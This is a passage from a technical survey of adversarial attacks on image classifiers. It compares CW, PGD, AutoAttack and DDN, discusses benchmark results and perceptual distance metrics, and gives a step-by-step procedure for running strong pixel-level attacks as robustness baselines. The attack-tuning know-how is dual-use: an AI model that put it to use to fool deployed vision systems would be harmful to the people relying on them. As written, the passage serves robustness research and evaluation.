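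Their argument rests on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i, which is P_i − y_i, where P_i is the probability of class i, and y_i is 1 for the class the loss treats as correct and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class. A distilled network gives that class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the gradient is about 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a class whose probability is almost 0, so the gradient for that logit is about 0 − 1 = −1, the largest magnitude it can have.

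The same formula gives +1 for the true class's logit. On a very confident network, targeted cross-entropy therefore pushes the leading logit down and the target's up, as CW's loss does. Yet Carlini and Wagner saw L-BFGS, a targeted attack, stall, probably because of rounding. Code that computes the target's probability first will round it to zero and lose the gradient. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this.

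In a small experiment, Katzir and Elovici trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart, distilled it at T = 30, and plotted its logits before and after each attack. The plain fast gradient sign method mostly failed, but a targeted version succeeded. They also draw a much broader conclusion, that a defence can block targeted attacks only by making the network impossible to train. This does not follow, because an attacker can have a useful gradient and still be unable to change the label within the permitted distance. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested two CIFAR-10 networks that kept about 68% accuracy against attacks, including targeted ones, with changes of up to 8/255.

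### The studies of 2017 and 2018

Two later studies extended the lesson from one defence to many. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), by the inventors of CW, examined ten detectors, which try to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly, and bypassed them all.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or misleading, much as distillation did. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Where a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they ran the real step forwards and used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

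This history explains why reviewers still ask for CW. It is weak evidence that CW is the best choice now, because the attacks it beat in 2016 are no longer the main alternatives.

### PGD

PGD, which Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 as both an attack and a way to train robust networks, replaces CW's distance penalty with a hard limit ε. Under L_infinity, each step is

x ← P(x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)),

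where α is the step size. P moves any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255, for example, a pixel that started at 0.50 always stays between 0.469 and 0.531. Under L_2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole change if it is longer than ε.

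PGD therefore needs no constant c and no tanh variable. It uses only the direction of the gradient. But a PGD run shows less than a CW run, because it tests only whether the attack can fool the model within ε.

Two of PGD's usual settings can make it weak. A fixed step size may be too large to settle on a good image or too small to reach one, and the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy shrinks when the model is very confident. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) shows the combined effect. For eleven of its robust ImageNet classifiers, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, at the same limit of 4/255. The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. One network was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4%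 to 43.1%).

### APGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses momentum and adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points in the run. If the loss has not been rising well enough, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

Croce and Hein paired it with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With z_y as the correct class's logit and z_(1) and z_(3) as the largest and third-largest logits, the attack maximises

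DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The numerator is the logit margin that CW uses, and the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, DLR is −1/2. Multiplying all three logits by 100, roughly as distillation would, leaves DLR at −1/2, while cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. CW adjusts to a change of scale by searching for a different c, but APGD does not do this search. A targeted version of the attack aims at several likely wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

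AutoAttack, from the same paper, runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the logit ratio. The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has hidden them. AutoAttack became the standard test for defences because users have almost nothing to tune. Like PGD, though, it measures accuracy at one ε, not the smallest successful change for each image.

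### DDN

DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, is the attack from the 2019 paper that called CW too slow for use in training. It looks for the smallest L_2 change, as CW does, but it needs only one run. At each step it:

1. moves along the gradient of the loss, scaled to a length that shrinks over the run;
2. cuts the permitted radius by 5% if the current image already fools the model, and raises it by 5% if not;
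3. rescales the change to exactly that radius.

If DDN starts from a radius of 1, about 22 successes in a row shrink it to 0.33, CW's mean distance for a random target on CIFAR-10. The radius then hovers around the distance to the decision boundary while the direction improves. CW has to finish a full run before it can correct a c that was too high or too low, whereas DDN corrects its radius at every step. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends the same idea to L_0, L_1 and L_infinity.

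Like PGD, DDN rescales the gradient, which cannot help if rounding has made the gradient exactly zero. DDN with untargeted cross-entropy could therefore still fail against defensive distillation.

### Ranking the attacks

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, limiting each to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark gives it correct predictions and zero gradients so it can't make further progress. The benchmark also keeps the best image found, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

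Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search to find the smallest ε at which they succeed. For each image, the benchmark runs the attack ten times, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it has bracketed that value, and then trying midpoints. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

The optimality score starts from a curve of the model's accuracy against the size of change allowed. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area A beneath it. A second curve uses the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. This curve has area A* and reaches zero at ε_0. If the model's accuracy on unaltered images is ρ, then

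optimality = (ρ·ε_0 − A) / (ρ·ε_0 − A*),

with both areas measured up to ε_0. If ρ = 0.9, ε_0 = 1, A* = 0.30 and A = 0.36, optimality is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. The score is relative to the attacks in the pool, so a better attack in future would lower everyone's.

On CIFAR-10, CW L_infinity was among the five worst L_infinity attacks, with 86.2% success and an optimality of 62.5%. Targeted APGD scored 97.6%. The published CW row lists two libraries, but its figures match the averages for only the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The version in Adversarial Library (AdvLib) has almost the same average optimality, 63.0%, with 99.1% success. The AdvLib average is low largely because of one network, where the attack fooled the model on every image but made changes so large that its optimality was 0.6%. Its optimality averaged 78.6% on the other four networks.

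CW L_2 did much better. The next table compares its optimality with DDN's on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks, starting with the undefended one. The "certified" network has a defence with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, and the "obfuscated" network has a defence that hides gradients. The other two used adversarial training, meaning they were trained on adversarial examples. The "calibrated" network also learned to be less confident on altered images, and the "augmented" network had extra training data. The last two columns are averages over the five networks.

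| L_2 attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented | Mean optimality | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 96.6 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 87.1 |
| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
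| CW, TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 79.5 |
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 100 |

On the undefended network, three versions of CW come within three points of DDN, so CW L_2 remains a reasonable baseline there. The choice of library matters far more, as the best and worst versions of CW differ by 31 points. On the certified and obfuscated networks, most or all versions of CW trail, and a semantic attack could look strong next to CW only because CW ran badly.

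### The objection about computation

In CW's defense, 1,000 steps is a tiny fraction of the 200,000 per image that Carlini and Wagner allowed when they compared loss functions. Cinà and colleagues had to shrink CW's settings to fit the whole search for c within the limit. If the search tries nine values of c, each gets about 110 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 that usually come close to the best result. The CIFAR-10 results also don't include Carlini's own code.

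The objection is strongest for the L_infinity version. That attack needs about 42 reductions of its threshold to reach its usual result on CIFAR-10, which would leave about 24 steps for each. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence of what a full run would achieve.

For L_2, the objection matters less. Most versions of CW already score about 95% on the undefended and augmented networks, so a longer search could add only a few points. Extra computation would also help the competing attacks, since 200,000 steps is enough for 200 complete runs of DDN or a long series of different attacks. The benchmark shows that CW is inefficient, but not whether it would still lose with unlimited time. It also suggests that running CW for a few hundred steps per image does not really test the attack that Carlini and Wagner described.

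### Benchmarks and leaderboards in 2026

The newest of these benchmarks does not include CW. Scionis and colleagues start with seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a version of APGD that adjusts its own radius, and build a combination for each norm. Their method repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack improves optimality most per added pass, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000. They chose the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others.

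Under L_2, the method selected ALMA, PDGD and the new version of APGD, but not DDN. Like CW, ALMA and PDGD weigh distance against misclassification, but they adjust the weight during the run instead of starting again for each value of c.

With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks under L_1, 12 under L_2 and 10 under L_infinity. At the single L_infinity limit that leaderboards use, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, so it remains a sound choice for reporting accuracy at a standard L_infinity limit. Under L_2, the combinations lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

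The main public leaderboard is *RobustBench*, which ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and invites attacks tailored to a particular defence where AutoAttack may have overestimated it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts these entries:

| Dataset and limit | Robust models listed |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity 8/255 | 38 |
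| ImageNet, L_infinity 4/255 | 30 |

The CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10.

Ranking defences at a single limit can mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L_2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Rankings also depend on the norm. The network that ranked first under L_infinity ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

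### Running a pixel baseline

The following procedure suits a paper that compares a semantic attack with a pixel attack.

1. **Choose the norm and state it.** L_2 gives continuity with earlier papers that used CW. L_infinity allows comparison with most published defences.
2. **Choose the attack.** For L_2, run DDN and add ALMA, PDGD or targeted APGD if time allows. For L_infinity, run targeted APGD and add FMN. For L_0, σ-zero is the clear leader, with an optimality of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against 85.3% for the next best. Include CW L_2 as well if readers will compare the results with older papers.
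3. **Choose a loss based on logits.** Use the logit margin or the logit ratio, and give the attack the model's raw scores.
4. **Set the steps.** Start with 1,000 for DDN or APGD. For CW, allow at least 1,000 for each of nine values of c. Then double the number on a sample of images. If the median distance falls noticeably, the first setting was too short.
5. **Add restarts after the main run.** Scionis and colleagues used up to five random starts and also aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. Restarts should add to the main run's steps, not reduce them.
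6. **Keep the smallest successful change for each image.** Take it across all attacks and restarts, after rounding to 256 levels. Every attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, so more attempts can lower the figure but never raise it.
7. **Plot success against budget.** If four images need changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, success is 50% at a limit of 0.3 and 75% at 0.5. The whole curve shows whether a result depends on a convenient choice of limit.
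8. **Remove the limit and check that success reaches 100%.** If an unlimited attack still fails on some images, the attack is faulty or poorly matched to the model, and its failures are no evidence of robustness.
9. **Report the library, its version and every setting,** including the number of passes per image.

A face verifier that compares embeddings has no class logits, so the logit ratio is undefined and AutoAttack cannot run unchanged. PGD and DDN can still follow the gradient of the distance between the altered face's embedding and the target's. The pixel attack and the semantic attack should use the same match threshold.

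### Faults that make a baseline look weak

Most of the faults below come from the tests by Cinà and colleagues, and several are defaults that a user would not notice.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The model returns probabilities instead of logits | CW's loss turns into one that succeeded on only 44% of images in Carlini and Wagner's tests |
| The attack uses an unsuitable loss | On ImageNet under L_infinity, APGD scored 39.1% in code that used cross-entropy and 97.0% in code that used the logit ratio |
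| Restarts use up the allowed passes | ART's default of five starts ruined its L_1 version of APGD |
| The code computes gradients wastefully | Some versions of CW and FAB make two backward passes where one would do |
| The code returns the last image instead of the best | The reported distance is too large, or a success counts as a failure |
| Only one of the attacks rounds pixel values | On one network, AdvLib's DDN scored 82.4% in its standard version and 98.0% in the version that appears to skip rounding |
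| The attack never runs | TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes |

The loss may not explain the whole gap in the second row, because Cinà and colleagues changed more than the loss, and the same cross-entropy code did well on CIFAR-10. The fault in the last row is easy to miss in a results table because the attack still had a 5.2% success rate on the undefended network. That network presumably misclassified about one image in twenty before the attack. Counting only images the network originally classified correctly would have brought the figure to zero and exposed the fault.

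## What an L_p distance misses about appearance

Researchers who rank pixel attacks by L_p norm assume that a small change in pixel values leaves an image looking the same. Carlini and Wagner took this assumption from earlier work and acknowledged its limits: "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity." They left the search for a better metric to future research.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) explains two ways L_p distance can fail to match perceived similarity. An image can look like the original yet be far from it in L_p, so a defence built around an L_p limit overlooks it. An attack can also stay within its L_p limit and still change an image's appearance enough that people misread it. The model's new answer may then be right, in which case the image is not an adversarial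 example.

To measure appearance, some studies ask people whether an image has changed, and others ask what it shows. The results can differ, because a viewer who notices that a picture of a horse looks grainy will usually still say it shows a horse.

### Four changes with the same L_2 norm

An L_p norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on where they are or whether they make a pixel lighter or darker. The table shows four ways to alter a plain grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

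| Change | L_0 | L_2 | L_infinity | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 0.03 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.03 | Slightly lighter grey |
| Every pixel lighter or darker by 0.03, at random | 10,000 | 3.0 | 0.03 | Faint grain |
| One 10 by 10 patch brighter by 0.3 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.3 | A pale square |
| 100 scattered pixels brighter by 0.3 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.3 | Specks |

L_2 is 3 in every row, from 0.03 times the square root of 10,000 in the first two and 0.3 times the square root of 100 in the others. Few people would notice the overall brightening without the original beside it, but anyone would see the square. Reporting L_infinity as well distinguishes these two changes, but no L_p norm distinguishes the brightening from the grain, or the square from the specks.

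In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L_2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

### Large distances that look the same

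Shifting an image's contents slightly can produce a very large L_p distance. Suppose a 100 by 100 image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. The L_2 norm of this change is 100, the largest possible for an image of that size, yet the image still shows the same stripes.

Photographs give less extreme examples. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 by 32 photographs that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The L_2 distances from the originals were at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4. CW's mean L_2 distance for a randomly chosen target class on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size, was 0.33.

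Lighting has a similar effect. Brightening a 100 by 100 grey photograph by 0.1 gives an L_2 norm of 10 and an L_infinity norm of 0.1. This L_infinity norm is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255, although viewers would see the same scene in slightly stronger light.

Defences built around an L_p limit therefore miss some attacks. Networks hardened against L_infinity attacks are still vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on L_infinity adversarial examples. It was 49.0% accurate against pixel changes of up to 8/255, but only 4.8% accurate against an attack that slightly warps the image.

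### Small distances that mislead people

Sharif and colleagues tested the opposite failure on 399 people, recruited online. Each person labelled 25 images, all from one of three sets:

- unaltered images;
- ordinary adversarial examples, designed to fool only a network;
- images at a similar distance from the originals, designed to mislead people as well.

For L_0, a member of the team made the misleading images by redrawing MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For L_2, an algorithm started from a version of the photograph with low structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local patterns in two images. The algorithm then adjusted that version to fool the network while keeping the L_2 distance fixed. For L_infinity, the researchers ran PGD on the photograph and lowered its SSIM after each step. The table gives people's average accuracy.

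| Norm and images | Distance | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L_0 result is the most striking because the redrawn digits had slightly fewer changed pixels than the ordinary adversarial examples. The other two limits are generous. The L_2 limit of 6 is 18 times CW's mean on CIFAR-10, and the L_infinity limit of 0.1 is almost eight times its mean. The study shows what changes a limit permits rather than those CW usually produces. Sharif and colleagues say that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, and that earlier attacks may well have been imperceptible.

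Some L_p norms match appearance better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists pairs of MNIST digits that are unusually close together, including a 7 and a 9 with an L_2 distance of 3.21. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.2 leaves it readable but gives an L_2 distance of 5.6, so the noisy copy is further from the original than the 7 is from the 9. The order is correct under L_infinity, where the noisy copy is 0.2 from the original and the 7 is 0.996 from the 9.

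### Invariance-based examples

L_infinity can fail on MNIST too, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with what they call invariance-based adversarial examples. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the correct one. An invariance-based example changes the correct answer but not the model's. If f(x) is the model's label for image x and O(x) is the label people give, the altered image x* must satisfy

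f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

People must also still recognise x* as a member of some class, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

To make these images, the researchers took a digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. For L_0, they grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and copied only some of the clusters, to keep the change small. They also made 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label.

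| Method | Limit | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, L_0 | none set; successes averaged 26 pixels | 55% |
| Automatic, L_infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, L_infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, L_infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, L_infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

CW's L_0 attack fooled an undefended MNIST network by changing an average of 16 pixels, only 10 fewer than the 26 that turned one digit into another.

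The researchers then tested a network proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any L_infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images made at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for many of these images.

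On the successful L_0 images, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended networks agreed with them between 27% and 58% of the time. Training a network to ignore every change up to a limit also teaches it to ignore any meaningful changes within that limit. A lower limit avoids this but leaves the network exposed to larger changes that would not change a person's answer. If the norm does not match human judgement, no single limit solves both problems.

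The mismatch between L_p distance and appearance is worse on MNIST than on most photographs. MNIST digits are thin strokes on a black background, so changing a few pixels can alter a digit's shape. MNIST attacks are also allowed an L_∞ limit of 0.3 or 0.4, about ten times the 8/255 used for photographs.

### Attacked photographs that people cannot classify

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people classify images attacked within the usual limit of 8/255. The team's best CIFAR-10 network was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack at that limit. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images the network got wrong. The three people also classified the unaltered versions, and their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked ones.

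The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

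If people correctly classified every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, so a perfect score on this benchmark would mean disagreeing with people on some images. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate the human ceiling precisely. The 7% of test images that became invalid also came from attacking a robust network, which is insensitive to most fine noise, so the attack had to alter features that people use too. That makes 7% a poor estimate for CW on an undefended network, where much smaller changes are enough.

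### Where CW noise shows

People may see the noise CW adds even when the subject of the image stays clear. The distance term in its L_2 attack penalizes a given change equally anywhere in the image. If altering a patch of clear sky lowers the loss slightly more than altering foliage by the same amount, the attack alters the sky. Small changes are easier to see on a smooth surface than among the larger natural variations in leaves or gravel.

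The distance term also treats red, green and blue alike, although human vision does not. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, added random noise of up to 15 levels to a solid green patch. The same noise was visible in the green channel but not in the blue channel, although every L_p norm was equal in the two cases.

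Raising the confidence margin κ makes the noise easier to see because the attack has to change the image more. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with an untargeted CW attack on Inception v3. The total colour difference, on a scale explained below, was 54 at κ = 0, 159 at κ = 20 and 242 at κ = 40. Their sample images at κ = 40 have visible noise in smooth areas. Anyone who raises κ to improve transfer should therefore check the images again.

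Attacks with the same L_p limit can also differ in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an L_infinity limit of 16 levels. The researchers told the participants that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half, these figures rank the attacks but do not show how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

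### Replacing L_2 with colour distance

One repair keeps the CW attack and changes its distance term. Zhao and colleagues use CIEDE2000, an international standard for the perceived difference between two colours. It describes each colour by lightness (L), chroma (C, its intensity) and hue (H), and computes

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R].

Large studies of human vision supplied the scaling factors S and the term R, which accounts for the interaction between chroma and hue. As a rough guide, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a difference below 1 as imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 as visible on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 as visible at a glance.

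The modified attack, PerC-C&W, minimises

‖ΔE(x, x')‖_2 + λ · f(x'),

where ΔE(x, x') lists the colour difference at every pixel, f is CW's logit loss and λ does the job of c. The rest of the attack stays the same, including the tanh variable and the search for the constant. A faster version, PerC-AL, alternates between two kinds of step. If the image does not yet fool the model, it takes a step that lowers the classification loss, and otherwise it takes one that reduces the colour difference.

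The table gives mean results for targeted attacks at the largest budgets tested. L_infinity is in levels out of 255.

| Attack | L_2 | L_infinity | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

Both colour-based versions rank last by L_2 but first by colour difference. Dividing the totals by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical colour difference per pixel of 0.38 for CW and 0.23 for PerC-C&W. Both are well below 1, but changes can still be visible where they are concentrated.

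This is weak evidence that people would prefer the new images, because Zhao and colleagues scored the attacks on the quantity their own versions minimise and supported the scores with sample pictures instead of a study of viewers. In a separate comparison, *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) reports that PerC-AL again had a smaller colour difference than CW, 91 against 153, but distorted the broad, smooth components of the image more than twice as much.

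*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points out that CIEDE2000 is complicated to optimise and does not correspond to an L_p distance in any colour space. That paper instead uses plain distance in the older CIELAB colour space, which is simpler but matches human vision less closely. Zhao and colleagues add that their method does not work well in smooth regions with little colour, such as a grey wall. CIEDE2000 also does not account for movement, because it compares images pixel by pixel, so the shifted stripes would still be as far from the original as black is from white at every pixel.

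### Learned perceptual distance

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the internal activations of a neural network instead of pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Pass both images through the same image classifier and record the outputs of its layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's outputs by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and join all the layers into one long list, φ(x).
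4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists, ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖_2.

Each output summarises a neighbourhood of pixels, such as an edge or a patch of texture, so a small shift usually affects LPIPS much less than it affects L_2. The original version of LPIPS also weights the outputs to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights.

Their main attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), borrows CW's logit margin and its method of turning a constraint into a penalty. It maximises

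margin(x') − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖_2 − ε),

where the margin is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The penalty is zero until the LPIPS distance exceeds ε, and the attack searches for a λ that keeps the image within that limit. LPA is therefore a fixed-budget attack, unlike CW.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human vision by showing online participants an original photograph and an altered copy, each for one second with a brief blank screen between them, and asking whether they were the same. They collected 14,000 answers about seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated strongly (0.94) with its mean LPIPS distance. L_2 distance correlated less strongly than LPIPS did, even when LPIPS used an untrained network. These correlations use averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could be less reliable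 at ranking individual images.

The researchers also trained networks on images generated by a faster version of LPA. The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of one of these networks with that of networks trained on L_p attacks, using 100 classes from ImageNet. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L_infinity | L_2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
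|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L_2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| LPIPS | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The JPEG attack alters the coefficients that the file format uses to store an image. The network trained with LPIPS was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it withstood all of them on 32.5% of images. It was less accurate than the L_2 network on unaltered images and against L_2 attacks, and its accuracy fell to 2.4% under LPA.

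### How well the metrics match people

The newest evidence on learned metrics is mixed. In the user study for *UniSlider* (2026), a paper on image editing, people saw an original image and two edited versions for each of 15 scenes and said which edit had changed the image more. DreamSim and TPIPS, two newer metrics trained on human comparisons, agreed best with people, followed by LPIPS and a metric based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. The metrics' values also rose roughly in proportion to the change people perceived, even though DreamSim and TPIPS were trained only on which of two images is closer to a third, not on how much closer it is.

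*CLPIPS* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison that found correlations with human perception "far from perfect", even for modern metrics, and concludes that general metrics still miss judgements specific to a task or a user. To address this, it retrains LPIPS on people's rankings for one task.

An older alternative, SSIM, can go badly wrong on faces. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the result scored as more similar to the original (0.95, where 1 means identical) than a copy of the original with uniform noise did (0.87).

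Learned metrics are themselves neural networks, so attackers can fool them too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that small adversarial changes mislead both LPIPS and DreamSim. R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on such changes, and LipSim, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, are attempts to fix this. A low LPIPS score is therefore weaker evidence that an image looks like the original when the attack minimised LPIPS directly than when the attack never used it.

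*RAID* (2025) is a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. At an L_infinity limit of 8/255, its images have a mean LPIPS of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the same limit distorts some images far more than others. At 32/255, the mean rises to 0.40. The paper rightly avoids calling even the smallest changes imperceptible.

A perfect distance metric may be out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues call a metric "aligned" if every image is closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Anyone with such a metric could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Building an aligned metric is therefore at least as hard as classifying every image correctly.

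Even a perfect measure of visible change would be the wrong way to judge a semantic attack. When an attack changes hair colour, the change is supposed to be visible, so a good perceptual metric should give a large distance.

### The case for keeping L_p

L_p norms have advantages. Anyone who computes the L_2 distance between two image files on the same scale gets the same number, whereas an LPIPS distance depends on the network and on whether the implementation uses the learned weights. Goodfellow also values norms because they are easy to implement and study mathematically. The MNIST guarantee of 87% was possible only because an L_infinity limit defines an exact set of images. The guarantee's weakness was that the limit was large enough to include some images that showed a different digit.

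L_p robustness is also necessary for resisting all invisible changes if the limit is small enough that people cannot see any change within it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPA could fool their network on nearly all of the images that L_2 attacks could. But L_p robustness is not sufficient, since the network with 55.7% accuracy under L_infinity attacks withstood all five attacks on only 0.5% of images.

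Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained to resist even small L_infinity changes, below 0.1, were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks. This is a reason to be careful about optimising a network for L_p robustness, but an error caused by a change within a small limit is still a failure.

The L_2 norm in particular works well as a baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the five attacks in their table on networks hardened against each one, and L_2 attacks succeeded most often for a given level of visibility. CW's changes are also usually small. Its mean L_infinity change on an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.013, less than half the limit at which Bartoldson and colleagues found images that people could no longer classify. L_p distance is a less reliable guide to appearance when CW attacks a robust network or uses a high κ, because both require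 larger changes.

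## How attribute-level attacks are built

An attribute-level attack starts with an image editor, a neural network that edits a photograph to match a list of attribute values, such as "blond hair" and "no eyeglasses". The attacker feeds the edited photograph into the target model. Because the editor and the target are both neural networks, one backward pass gives the gradient of the target's loss with respect to any of the editor's attribute values or internal values. The attacks in this section differ mainly in which of these values they change. Some change only a few attribute values, while others change hundreds of thousands of internal values and have about as much freedom as a pixel attack.

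### Image editors with attribute controls

Most attribute editors have an encoder, which turns a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers called a feature map or latent code, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an image. Training them is difficult because nobody has thousands of pairs of photographs that differ only in one attribute, such as hair colour.

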